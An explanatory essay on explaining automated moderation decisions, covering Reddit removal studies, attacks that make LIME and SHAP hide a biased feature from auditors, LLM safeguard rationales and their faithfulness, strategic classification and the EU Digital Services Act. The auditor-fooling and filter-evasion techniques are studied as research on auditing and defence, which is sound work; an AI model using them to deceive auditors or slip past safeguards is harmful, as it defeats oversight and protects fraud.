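The 2020 and 2024 experiments had different participants and tasks, but both found a saving in time and no improvement in accuracy. Accuracy improved only in *BiasX*, where the explanations pointed out something that participants might otherwise have missed. Wrong explanations misled the *BiasX* crowdworkers, but Calabrese and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy among the Snapchat moderators, who knew the policy well and had been told not to judge the explanations.

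### Users whose posts were removed

Most of the research on affected users comes from Reddit, where communities have their own rules and volunteer moderators. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Reddit didn't notify users automatically, and some who weren't notified made up their own theories about how moderation worked.

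In a survey by Jhaver and colleagues, users who received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to be willing to post again, as were users who had read the community's rules. These associations may have other causes, since a community that explains its removals may also have clearer rules or friendlier moderators. The researchers didn't try to judge whether each removal was justified, so the results only show how users felt about removals, including deserved ones.

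A second 2019 study, *Transparency in moderation really matters* by Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, looked at users' behaviour rather than their attitudes. According to its abstract, the researchers linked removal explanations to users' later posts and later removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), which Jhaver co-wrote, says the study found that users who get explanations in a community tend to post better there afterwards.

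That is encouraging, but fewer removals can also mean that users have become better at evasion. The plumber and the scammer both changed their links, and neither was blocked again. A study that counts only removals would count both as having learned to follow the rules. Someone would have to read what they sent next to tell them apart.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Who, Why, and How*, where they say it is unclear whether explanations produce real compliance or "strategic circumvention". They analysed 11.8 million removal explanations that Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. Because every user in the data had received an explanation, the study can only compare different kinds of explanation and can't confirm or contradict the earlier finding.

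The researchers estimated how likely each user was to respond in one of three ways:

- Self-censorship: the user posts much less than before.
- Resistance: moderators keep removing an unusually large share of the user's posts.
- Compliance: the user does neither.

By this definition, a successful evader counts as compliant.

Users who heard from a bot were the most likely to comply. Their average probability of compliance was 7.8 points higher than for users who heard from a shared moderator-team account, and 4.5 points higher than for those who heard from a moderator's personal account. They were also less likely to withdraw. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take an automated message less personally.

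Another possibility is that bots handle easier cases. More than half of their messages concerned account problems, such as an account that was too new to post, compared with less than a fifth of the messages from moderator teams and personal accounts. The bots' advantage remained within each type of violation, but cases of the same type can still differ, and the researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes. Even so, automated explanations don't seem to put users off.

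### Naming the rule and naming the words

A notice can include the rule that a post broke, the words that broke it, or both. The rule is usually public already, but the words may help users evade the classifier by revealing what it detects.

The Snapchat experiment tested the rule and the tagged words separately with moderators, and only the tagged words helped. This may not hold for users. The moderators had little use for the rule because they knew the policy by heart, but more than a third of the Reddit users in the survey didn't know why their posts had been removed, and naming the rule would have told many of them something new.

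The Reddit studies don't compare explanations that name only the rule with explanations that also name the decisive words. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gonçalves and colleagues in which sending users to general community guidelines made moderation seem less fair, while more transparent explanations increased trust. This suggests a link to the rules isn't enough, but a notice could be much more specific without quoting the decisive words.

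Zhou and colleagues also found that users tended to resist longer messages more, especially if they had posted harmful or low-quality content. Step-by-step reasoning in a message was associated with less resistance when the problem was formatting, but more resistance when the problem was the user's account. They interpret this to mean that reasoning helps when a rule is clear and the user can correct the mistake. For example, a user can add a required label to a title and repost, but can only wait if their account is too new.

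These associations are weak evidence because most users had no further removals, and only 33 of the 480 interactions the researchers tested between wording and context remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the pattern is convenient for operators because formatting rules are among the safest to explain in detail. A user who follows the advice has fixed the violation itself.

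### Helpful explanations need not be faithful

Carton and colleagues also tested two other kinds of highlighting, and one of them shows why an explanation's usefulness is a poor test of whether it is true. Their classifier chose words from a comment and then based its prediction only on those words, so the ordinary highlights showed everything that went into the final prediction. The alternative highlights were toxic words picked out by a separate, much simpler model, regardless of what the classifier had used. Participants who saw these highlights were right 51.8% of the time and took 9.9 seconds per comment, almost the same as with the classifier's own highlights.

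An operator therefore can't conclude from its moderators' speed or satisfaction that an explanation is faithful. The Snapchat tags and the best explanations in *BiasX* described the posts, and would have been the same whichever classifier had flagged them. Such a description may be all a moderator needs to decide about a post, but it isn't enough for an engineer looking for a fault in the classifier or a regulator who wants to know whether the classifier discriminates.

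### Hiding a feature from LIME and SHAP

Attributions from LIME and SHAP are supposed to describe the classifier itself. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest operator can build a classifier that makes biased decisions but gets innocent-looking attributions.

Both methods learn about a classifier by scoring altered copies of the input, and the altered copies often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues trained a second model to tell the two apart and used it as a switch:

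e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) if x looks like an altered copy

Here f is the biased classifier, ψ is a harmless one, and e is the combination the operator deploys. Real people get decisions from f. When an auditor runs LIME or SHAP, most of the scores come from ψ, so the attributions mostly describe ψ.

The researchers tested this on three datasets: COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants in Florida; Communities and Crime, which describes American communities; and German Credit, which contains records of loan applicants. The biased classifiers used only race or gender, and the harmless classifier used one unrelated feature. The table shows how often the attack moved the top ranking away from the sensitive feature, and how often the combined classifier still made the same decision as the biased classifier on real records.

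| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Biased decisions kept when fooling SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the weight of the unrelated feature went from 0 to 0.42.

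SHAP was harder to fool than LIME. Its values have to add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, which tends to spread credit over several features. When the harmless classifier used two unrelated features, the attack removed race from first place in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Fooling SHAP also meant losing some biased decisions, because the switch sometimes misclassified a real record as an altered copy and gave that person a decision from the harmless classifier. With LIME, the combined classifier kept every biased decision.

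The attack also depended on the operator correctly guessing the auditor's explanation method. A classifier built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, though it still fooled LIME when LIME's settings were changed. An auditor would therefore do better to use several methods and not announce them in advance.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. They used the same data and mostly the original code, so this confirms the calculation more than it extends the finding. They also proposed a defence that multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. It withstood the existing attacks better than either method alone, but they acknowledge that the result is limited because they didn't test it against an attack designed to defeat it.

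Slack and colleagues used tables of personal data, not text. A similar switch might work on text, since LIME deletes words at random and leaves broken sentences that a model could learn to recognise. But real posts often contain broken sentences too, and the switch would have to send those to the biased classifier.

### Hiding a feature through the background data

A dishonest operator can also change the data behind the explanation without changing the classifier. In the earlier scam filter example, the Shapley value of the new account was 0.183 when the background contained only established accounts, and zero when it contained only new ones. If nine in ten background accounts are new, the value falls by 90%, from 0.183 to 0.018. The arithmetic is correct, but the filter still treats new accounts as harshly as before.

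A crude change like this is easy to catch, because the average score of the background messages rises from 0.10 to 0.19 and anyone who compares them with ordinary mail will see that too many come from new accounts. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a subtler way to choose the background data.

They imagined a company whose classifier gives two groups different average scores. The company tells an auditor that the difference comes from legitimate features, such as physical strength for a job that requires heavy lifting. To check this, the auditor calculates how much of the difference SHAP attributes to the sensitive feature. The full data is confidential, so the company supplies a sample from each group, and the auditor runs SHAP on the samples.

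The company draws one sample honestly. For the other, it makes some records more likely to be picked, setting the probabilities to bring the attribution of the sensitive feature as close to zero as possible while keeping the distribution of scores similar to that in the full data. It keeps the distributions similar because the auditor knows the scores of all the records and runs statistical tests to check that the samples match them.

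Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 such attacks on four datasets, with 200 records in each sample. On COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, the typical attack reduced the attribution of the sensitive feature by about 90%. On the census income and Communities and Crime datasets, the typical reduction was about 50%, although one attack reached 90%. The auditor's tests were sound, with false alarms in no more than 5% of honest samples, but they consistently failed to detect the manipulation.

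This attack is worrying because it works even when the auditor does the calculation himself, using the real classifier and standard software. He can repeat the result, but always with the company's sample. If he picked the records himself, the company could not select them to mislead him, and if he could see more than the scores, he might notice the selection. The attack also hides only one feature at a time, and works only if SHAP treats features as independent, as most of the standard software does.

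### Choosing what to disclose

A platform with no discrimination to hide can face the same temptation. Suppose its scam filter relies heavily on account age, and the platform fears that scammers will start ageing their accounts if they find out. It could leave account age out of its explanations, or it could pick a background in which account age gets no credit. Either choice keeps the secret, but if the platform leaves account age out, it can tell the sender that it has withheld something. If it picks the background instead, the sender gets what looks like a complete explanation and has no reason to doubt it.

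It can also happen by accident. The standard SHAP software randomly samples 100 records from any larger background dataset, and an engineer may reasonably try several backgrounds and keep the one that gives the clearest explanations. If those explanations are also the least embarrassing, outsiders can't tell whether the engineer chose that background for that reason.

An ordinary sender can't check any of this, because she sees one attribution and doesn't know the background data or the method. The operator can disclose both, so that she at least knows what comparison was made. Only someone who can choose the background data and test the classifier on real messages can prove that the explanation is honest.

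### Rationales written by language models

Some newer content classifiers are language models that read a policy and reason about whether a message breaks it. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the developer supplies a written policy along with the message, reply or conversation to classify. The developer can therefore revise the policy without retraining the model.

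The developer sees the model's verdict and its full chain of thought, the text the model generates while reaching the verdict. A trust and safety engineer who disagrees with the verdict can look for the point where the model misread the message or the policy, then reword the policy. A SHAP value shows which word affected the verdict, but not that the model treated a quotation as a threat.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page states that the model's raw chain of thought is for developers and safety practitioners, not general users. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, which covers the related general-purpose models, gives two reasons for not showing it to users. It may contain harmful content, and it may reveal information the developer wants to keep private, such as rules in the model's instructions.

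For a content classifier, those rules are the platform's policy. Suppose the internal policy is to block shortened links from accounts less than 30 days old. A scammer could learn exactly how long to wait from a chain of thought that quotes this rule, but not from an attribution for account age. And since the model is public, someone who knows the policy and finds out which model and settings the platform uses could test messages on his own computer without the platform noticing.

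A developer can instead write a separate, shorter rationale for the user, or have a model write one. This avoids quoting the policy, but it adds another step between whatever drove the decision and the explanation the user reads.

### Are written rationales faithful?

The case for trusting a model's reasoning is that the model writes it before reaching a verdict. *RSafe* (2025) describes a two-stage safeguard that writes a rationale based on the policy, then turns it into a verdict. The paper concludes that each blocking decision can be traced to the violations named in the reasoning.

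The order makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the second stage also receives the message, its output may depend on something the rationale never mentions. A model may also be inclined towards a verdict from the start and write reasoning that supports it.

Language models can write justifications on demand. *GSPR* (2025) includes a prompt with the correct label and category for a message and an instruction to explain why they apply. The model's response may explain the policy very well, but the model was given the label, so its text can't be evidence of how a classifier reached its decision.

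*ConsisGuard* (2026) defines a well-grounded rationale as one that identifies the risk, cites or paraphrases the relevant rule, and connects the rule to the message. A weak rationale is generic, cites irrelevant rules, or doesn't explain why the message is or isn't allowed. An operator could use this standard to reject empty notices, such as one that says only that a request "could enable cyber harm". However, a rationale written after the decision could also meet the standard, which measures how well a rationale justifies the decision, not whether it is faithful.

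A more direct check is to change the feature that the rationale cites. If the rationale for blocking an invoice cites its shortened link, an engineer can substitute the full address and run the model again. If the model still blocks the invoice and the new rationale cites the word "urgent", the first rationale was incomplete at best, though it may not have been false, because either feature might have been enough by itself. An engineer would have to repeat the check over many messages to learn how far to trust the rationales.

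### What each kind of explanation gives its reader

Suppose the plumber gets a rationale for her blocked invoice: "The message asks for urgent payment through a link that hides its destination." She learns what was wrong with the link and can see that using the full address would fix it. An attribution of +0.40 for the link and +0.15 for "urgent" shows her what counted most, but she has to guess why. The attribution could also include words such as "to" and "away", as Integrated Gradients did for one harmless comment in an earlier example.

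The scammer can use the rationale in the same way. The attribution also shows him which changes to try first, and may reveal that something he hadn't thought of, such as his account's age, counted against him. A rationale can easily leave such things out, but it can reveal a precise condition from the policy.

| | Written rationale | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| What an honest sender gains | A reason she can connect to a rule, and often a way to fix the problem | The features that counted most, without the reason |
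| What an evader gains | The concern he has to get around, and possibly the policy's exact conditions | A ranking of what to change first, possibly including features he hadn't considered |
| How an auditor can check it | By changing the message and comparing verdicts, since no formula produces the text | By repeating the calculation, with the same method and suitable background data |

This comparison follows from what each explanation contains. None of the experiments described here gave the same honest senders and evaders both kinds.

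An unfaithful explanation misleads both the plumber and the scammer, but it probably harms the plumber more. If the filter blocked their invoices mainly because the accounts were new, but the notice gives the links as the reason, the plumber changes her link and gets blocked again. She has a customer waiting and little reason to believe the next notice. The scammer has lost one message out of thousands and has learned that the link wasn't the problem.

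## Does keeping the reasons secret prevent gaming?

Secrecy stops some evaders and slows others, but a persistent evader can learn much of what the operator is hiding by sending messages and seeing which get through. Honest senders rarely test the classifier this way, so secrecy can leave them knowing less about the rules than evaders do. How well secrecy works depends on how many attempts evaders get, how much they stand to gain, and whether they can change the features of a message that the classifier detects and still do the same harm.

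### The case for secrecy

Spam filters often rely on cues that scammers can easily avoid, such as shortened links. Such a cue is useful only until scammers learn about it, and then the operator has to find another. A scammer who gets an explanation can also share it with other scammers.

Imperfect secrecy still helps if it prolongs an evader's search for a way past the filter until the operator closes the evader's account or changes the filter. Each disclosure shortens that search. This argument can justify hiding the decision as well as the reasons, as Anthropic did with one safeguard until June 2026.

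*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the "price of transparency" as the designer's cost when the algorithm is public divided by the cost when it is secret. This comparison assumes that users can act strategically only when the algorithm is public. If users can work out the algorithm anyway, secrecy saves the designer less than the ratio suggests.

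### The case against secrecy

The writer Cory Doctorow made the best-known argument against secrecy in 2022, on his site Pluralistic. He pointed out that moderation, like any security problem, has defenders and attackers, but platforms ignore a basic principle of security engineering. Engineers distrust a system that is safe only while attackers don't know how it works, because its designers tend to overlook their own mistakes. Large technology companies would never use a secret encryption method that no outsider had tried to break, yet they defend secrecy in moderation.

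Doctorow argues that secrecy favours the most determined abusers. They have time to experiment with throwaway accounts, so they learn exactly what counts as harassment and stop just short of it. Their victims don't know the rules, so an abuser can provoke a victim into breaking one, then report the victim and tell the moderators which rule was broken.

Abusers can also pool what they learn. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, cite a study of Uber drivers who used online communities to work out how to game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept updating the system to close them. The drivers didn't need explanations from Uber, but they couldn't rely on what they had learned for long.

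Doctorow's argument is stronger for rules than for signals. His example of the provoked victim shows the harm of hiding a rule, and a platform can publish its rules without listing the signals its classifier uses. His comparison with encryption is weaker for signals. A good encryption method remains secure after publication because each user still has a secret key. A filter that penalises shortened links has no such key, and outsiders who examine it can't repair it, because the signal stops working once scammers know about it. Doctorow accepts that secrecy defeats attackers who can't work out how a system is designed, but he gives no figures on how many abusers fit that description.

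### Strategic classification

Strategic classification is the mathematical study of classifiers whose subjects change their features to get a better result. The standard model comes from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three colleagues, which Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, summarise and extend. It has three steps:

1. The designer publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for a favourable decision and −1 for an unfavourable one.
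2. Each person has features x and can change them to u at a cost c(x, u). The designer knows these costs.
3. Each person chooses the u that maximises f(u) − c(x, u).

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2. A rejected person therefore makes a change if some acceptable version costs less than 2, and chooses the cheapest. The designer anticipates this and looks for the classifier with the lowest error after everyone has responded:

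err(f) = P[h(x) ≠ f(Δ(x))]

Here h(x) is the correct decision for the person's original features, and Δ(x) is what the person changes them to.

Suppose a marketplace gives new sellers a trust score from 0 to 10 and approves those who reach a threshold. Scores are spread evenly, and the honest sellers are those above 6. Sellers can pay 1 per point to raise their scores, which doesn't change how honest they are, and approval is worth 2 to them. If the threshold is 6, dishonest sellers between 4 and 6 pay to reach it, so the marketplace wrongly approves 20% of all sellers. If the threshold is 8, every honest seller can still reach it for 2 or less, but dishonest sellers would have to pay more than approval is worth, so the marketplace makes no mistakes.

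The marketplace can therefore publish its threshold and still get every decision right, but honest sellers between 6 and 8 now have to pay for an approval they already deserved. Ghalme and colleagues note that other researchers have studied this "social burden" on qualified people.

Hardt and his colleagues wanted a public classifier that performs about as well as a secret one would. They wrote that "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", since information can leak and outsiders can learn from the decisions they see.

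### When people have to guess

Ghalme and colleagues asked what happens if the designer builds a classifier to withstand gaming but keeps it secret. In their model, people see a sample of other people's features and results, use it to estimate the classifier, and respond to their estimate, f̂. The "price of opacity" is the resulting change in error:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Keeping the classifier secret leads the designer to make more mistakes if the error is higher when people respond to their estimate of the classifier than when they know the real one.

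In the marketplace example, a small misunderstanding can have a large effect. Suppose the real threshold is 8 but sellers think it is 7.8. Sellers between 6 and 7.8 raise their scores only to 7.8 and fail. Sellers between 7.8 and 8 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. Only 2% of sellers start between 7.8 and 8, the range they are wrong about, but the marketplace mistakenly rejects 20% of all sellers. The table shows its error rate for both thresholds.

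| Real threshold | Sellers know it | Sellers think it is 0.2 lower | Sellers think it is 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, chosen with gaming in mind | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 6, chosen without considering gaming | 20% | 0% | 18% |

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose result changes the "enlargement set". They prove that secrecy always works against these people, because the classifier rejects them but would have accepted them if they had known how it worked. Some of them deserved acceptance and some didn't, so:

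price of opacity = share of people in the set who deserved acceptance − share who didn't

A public classifier would have wrongly accepted the people in the set who didn't deserve acceptance, so their share is at most err(f, f). If the whole set's share is more than twice err(f, f), secrecy must increase the error.

In experiments on synthetic data and a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping a classifier secret could increase its prediction error considerably. Secrecy harmed applicants with few social connections the most.

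The lower row of the table shows how secrecy can help. If the marketplace ignored gaming when it chose its threshold, sellers who guess too low fail to exploit the mistake. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, so their work doesn't show that transparency is always better. Their argument mainly concerns firms that use a classifier designed for informed users but keep users uninformed.

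Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, modelled a different benefit of transparency, which is that publishing an algorithm can encourage users to develop the features a firm wants them to have. They found that publishing benefits the firm under a broad range of conditions, and in some cases makes the algorithm's predictions more accurate. This can happen even if most of the secret algorithm's accuracy comes from features that are only correlated with what the firm wants and that users can improve with almost no effort. Users don't always benefit.

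For example, an employer might find that good programmers tend to mention a certain tool on their CVs. If it publishes this, everyone will mention the tool, and the employer will learn nothing from those mentions. But if it also publishes that it gives weight to a difficult test, some applicants will study for the test and become better programmers.

### Do these assumptions fit content moderation?

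In Ghalme and colleagues' model, a seller who guesses wrong gets no second attempt. This describes the plumber fairly well, since she has a customer waiting and little interest in studying spam filters. But a scammer who fails with a score of 7.8 can try 7.9 and then 8. If the marketplace lets sellers apply repeatedly, secrecy will mostly keep out those who give up early, and many of them may be honest.

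In the marketplace, honest sellers have to improve their scores because the designer has raised the threshold to deter gaming. By contrast, most people who send an email never think about the filter, and their emails arrive anyway. They aren't part of the enlargement set, so the price of opacity for an ordinary spam filter could be small. It is probably higher for people whose legitimate content looks like a violation, such as those who quote hateful posts to challenge them.

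The standard model also assumes that everyone gains the same amount from a favourable decision, but a scammer may gain much more than an honest seller. Suppose approval is worth 4 to a dishonest seller and still 2 to an honest one. A threshold of 8 lets in the dishonest sellers between 4 and 6. A threshold of 10 keeps them out but also excludes honest sellers between 6 and 8. With any threshold from 8 to 10, the marketplace misjudges about 20% of sellers, and lower thresholds are worse. Anticipating gaming therefore can't fully replace secrecy when abusers are willing to do more than honest people to get approved.

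Wang and colleagues' argument depends on users having something desirable to put effort into. This fits a new forum member, who can learn to label posts correctly or cite sources. A scammer wants to deliver the same fraud, and encouraging them to write better invoices won't make it legitimate. Transparency could still help a platform tell scammers from honest users if the platform asked for something that is easy for real businesses to provide and hard for fake ones.

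Finally, operators can retrain their classifiers after people adapt, but the models in Hardt et al. and Ghalme et al. cover only one round. Both models help identify what determines whether secrecy prevents gaming, but a mail provider couldn't use either to estimate how many scams it would let through by explaining its decisions.

### Features that are part of the harm

In the marketplace, raising a score never makes a dishonest seller honest. In content moderation, some changes leave the harm as it was and others remove it. Cofone and Strandburg include this distinction in their four conditions for a disclosure to create a serious risk of gaming:

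- The classifier relies on a sufficiently imperfect stand-in for what the decision should depend on.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change to get a better result.
- The change is worth its cost to them.
- The change doesn't make them any more deserving of that result.

If any of these is missing, the operator can disclose the information without much risk. For instance, New York City assigns pupils to schools using priority rules and random numbers. Parents can't change a random number, yet officials have defended keeping the process secret partly because parents might game it.

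The same feature can be safe to disclose in one decision and risky in another.

| Feature named in the explanation | Can the sender change it and keep the harm? | Likely result of naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened link in a fake invoice | Yes | The fraud continues with a full link |
| Slur in a hateful post | Often, with a new spelling or a euphemism | The hatred may continue in other words |
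| Age of the sender's account | Yes, but he has to wait | The fraud is delayed |
| Private phone number in a post | No | Deleting the number ends the violation |
| Request for payment in a fake invoice | No, because it is how the scammer gets the money | Little benefit to the scammer, but little to the plumber either, since real invoices also ask for payment |

The distinction is less helpful when a rule has a vague limit. A harasser who learns which phrase broke the rule can replace it with a slightly milder one. The new post may comply with the rule and still hurt its target, which is the behaviour Doctorow describes. A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because the problem lies in the rule.

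### Choosing a classifier that is harder to game

An operator can also reduce its need for secrecy by choosing a classifier that depends less on easily changed features. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, tested this on Twitter bot detection. They specified which account characteristics a bot's owner could change and how changing one could affect another. For example, the owner could post more tweets, which might also increase the number of links, but couldn't change the number of followers.

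They then sampled possible changes at random and measured how often the classifier's prediction switched, to test whether at least 5% of possible changes would switch it. By their formula, ruling this out with 95% confidence takes at least 59 sampled changes, none of which switch the prediction.

The researchers trained 901 regression models with different settings and compared four ways of choosing one. They also trained 370 models that used only features the owner couldn't change. The table gives each chosen model's AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1.

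| How they chose the model | Models that passed | Gameable predictions, according to the method's own check | Gameable predictions, according to the exact check | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, ignoring gaming | 901 of 901 | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Only features the owner can't change | 370 of 370 | 0% | 0% | 0.570 |
| Simplified check for gaming | 687 of 901 | 0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
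| Exact check for gaming | 76 of 901 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

The model restricted to unchangeable features was only slightly better than guessing, so most of the useful information was in features that bots can change. This supports part of the case for secrecy. But a model found using the exact check reduced gameable predictions from 60% to 9.9% while lowering AUC by only 0.036. An operator that hadn't looked for such a model would have a weaker excuse for keeping its reasons secret.

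The simplified check reported that none of the chosen model's predictions were gameable, when 57.1% were. It was wrong because it didn't accurately represent which combinations of changes were possible. An operator could make the same mistake and release explanations that it believed were harmless.

These figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about what owners can change, and nobody tried to evade the classifiers. The test also considers random changes. If 4% of possible changes work, a prediction doesn't count as gameable, but an owner who tried changes at random would succeed after 25 attempts on average. An explanation could help him succeed sooner. Cheon and colleagues measured how open a classifier is to gaming, but not how much disclosing an explanation would add.

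### Keeping a defence secret

Operators may also want to hide whether they have protected a classifier against attack. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied the value of this information in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. They tested nine attacks on image classifiers, using 181 models in total, some ordinary and others with defences against images altered to cause mistakes.

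The attacker prepares altered images on his own model, then sends them to the defender's model. He tends to do better when both models are defended or neither is. The table shows how often one attack caused errors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| | Defender uses an ordinary model | Defender uses a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prepares on an ordinary model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
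| Attacker prepares on a defended model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender has to reveal its choice, it does best with a defended model. The attacker then prepares on a defended model too, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender can keep its choice secret, it can lower the expected error rate to 36.07% by using an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, so that the attacker can't be sure which model to prepare for. Disclosure therefore raises the expected error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

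Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on two datasets. Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure made no difference on one dataset and left the defender 0.18 points worse off on the other.

Disclosure could not have helped the defender in this comparison, because a defender that keeps its choice secret can still commit to one type of model, as a disclosing defender must, or it can alternate between types. The count of 11 out of 18 is therefore less informative than the size of the losses, which were small.

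They were small partly because the attacker in these games knows that the defender may have a defence and plans for it. Many earlier studies assumed a less careful attacker, who prepared only on ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack prepared on ordinary models caused errors on 16.89% of images when the target was defended, while the best attack prepared on a defended model caused errors on 29.47%. Telling the less careful attacker about the defence could therefore increase the share of images on which he causes errors by up to 12.58 percentage points.

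The study concerns images and discloses only whether a defence is in use. A feature attribution discloses different information, and usually much more, so the one-point figure can't be used to estimate the risk of explaining a moderation decision.

### Is the risk of gaming an excuse?

An operator may exaggerate the risk of gaming because secrecy also hides its mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on behalf of others who can't easily check the work. They treat organisations that make important decisions about people as agents of the public. Such an organisation may spend too little on accuracy, or focus on fixing the errors most likely to embarrass it, and then cite gaming as a reason to keep its decision process secret.

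Under their proposed test, the organisation would first publish how often it wrongly refuses and wrongly approves people, overall and for different groups. The pattern of these errors would determine how seriously to take its claims about gaming.

| Pattern of errors | How Cofone and Strandburg would treat a claim about gaming |
|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind | Usually weak, because an accurate system tends to measure something that is hard to fake |
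| Many errors of both kinds | Not persuasive, because people who adapt may well be correcting mistakes |
| Moderate errors, mostly wrongful refusals | More plausible, but many people could also use the information to correct mistakes |
| Moderate errors, mostly wrongful approvals | Suspicious, because the organisation already tolerates the kind of error that gaming causes |
| Moderate errors, with large differences between groups | The organisation should justify the differences, and disclosure may be worth some gaming |

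An organisation can rebut these presumptions with evidence. If it can't, it would have to disclose more, perhaps giving the details to an oversight body and only the less gameable parts to the public. Failing to produce any error rates would count against it.

The test could be applied to Meta's reported policy of banning advertisers only when its systems are at least 95% sure of fraud. Such a high threshold should produce few wrongful bans but miss many scams. If a platform with this policy refused to explain its bans because scammers might learn from the explanations, Cofone and Strandburg's reasoning would suggest asking why it already tolerated so many scams. The platform might have a good reason, such as the harm a wrongful ban does to a small business, but it would have to state that reason.

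The best reply is that a classifier may make few errors only because its cues are secret. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of police who identify gang members by watching who enters a hideout, which works perfectly until the gang finds out and moves. They consider such cases rare, because accurate systems usually measure something that people can't easily separate from what the decision is about. But their examples come mostly from hiring, credit and criminal justice. In spam filtering, shortened links are much like the hideout, because scammers can stop using them whenever they like. Error rates measured while a cue is secret don't show what would happen if it were disclosed.

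The reply also applies to inaccurate classifiers. A filter that stops only two-thirds of scams and blocks many genuine messages could still lose much of its benefit if scammers learned its cues. Cofone and Strandburg concede that sometimes "a secret, gameable proxy is the social optimum" because a better one would be too difficult or expensive to build.

This weakens the test for deciding what to disclose, but the case for publishing error rates remains. Cofone and Strandburg say these rates pose no legitimate gaming concern. That is slightly too strong, since a breakdown by language might show an evader where a filter is weakest, but the rates wouldn't show him how to change a particular message. They also suggest that an organisation claiming a serious risk of gaming should have to explain why it can't build an equally good system that it could safely disclose. The bot experiment shows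 what evidence such an organisation could offer. An operator using the model with an AUC of 0.763 would have to explain why it hadn't chosen the one with 0.727, which left far fewer predictions open to gaming.

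## What does the law require platforms to explain?

European law gives many users a right to reasons, but it rarely requires a platform to reveal how its classifier weighed each feature. The platform can often withhold technical details as long as the user learns enough to contest the decision. In the United States, two states have tried to require individual explanations, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether they may.

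### When a platform owes a user reasons

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied to most online services since February 2024. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information that users provide, to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict a user's content because they consider it illegal or contrary to their terms. The duty covers removal, demotion, stopped payments, suspended accounts and shadow banning, in which a platform hides a user's posts without telling them. It applies however the host reached the decision, but only if the host has the user's electronic contact details.

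The plumber's blocked invoice probably falls outside Article 17, which protects users of the service that imposes the restriction. She was not a user of the mail provider that blocked her invoice, but her customer was. It is also unclear whether a chatbot restricts hosted content when it refuses a prompt. The Act applies much more clearly to social platforms and marketplaces. Suppose the plumber posts an offer on a social platform, asking for a deposit through a shortened link, and a classifier removes the post as a suspected scam.

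### What a compliant notice looks like

Article 17 lists what a statement of reasons must contain at a minimum. The platform could meet these requirements with a notice like this invented example.

| Text of the notice | Requirement it meets |
|---|---|
| "We have permanently removed your post of 3 March throughout the EU." | The type of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration |
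| "The post asked for a deposit through a link that hides its destination. Nobody had reported it." | The facts and circumstances relied on, including whether the decision followed a report |
| "An automated system found the post and removed it." | Any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision |
| "Section 4 of our terms prohibits payment fraud. We consider the post fraudulent because readers could not see whom they would be paying." | The rule and an explanation of why the content breaks it |
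| "You can appeal free of charge for six months, use a certified dispute body, or go to court." | The ways to contest the decision |

If the platform considered the post illegal, it would have to cite the law instead of its terms.

The notice contains no score, threshold or feature attribution, because Article 17 requires none of them. The platform has to disclose that it used automation, but not how much the link counted compared with the word "deposit". It can comply without computing Shapley values, and sending them would not remove its obligation to cite a rule.

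A reason code alone would not be enough either. Article 17(4) requires the information to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and to reasonably allow the user to contest the decision effectively. If the plumber learned only that her post was "suspected payment fraud", she could insist that she was honest, but she couldn't address the evidence against her. If she also knew about the link, she could show that it leads to her own payment page.

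A scammer who receives the same notice learns to change his link. The Act allows some of this risk by requiring platforms to give the facts as well as the rule. It also requires them to explain in their terms their moderation policies and tools, including any algorithmic decision-making. Secret rules of the kind Doctorow criticised are therefore hard to reconcile with the Act.

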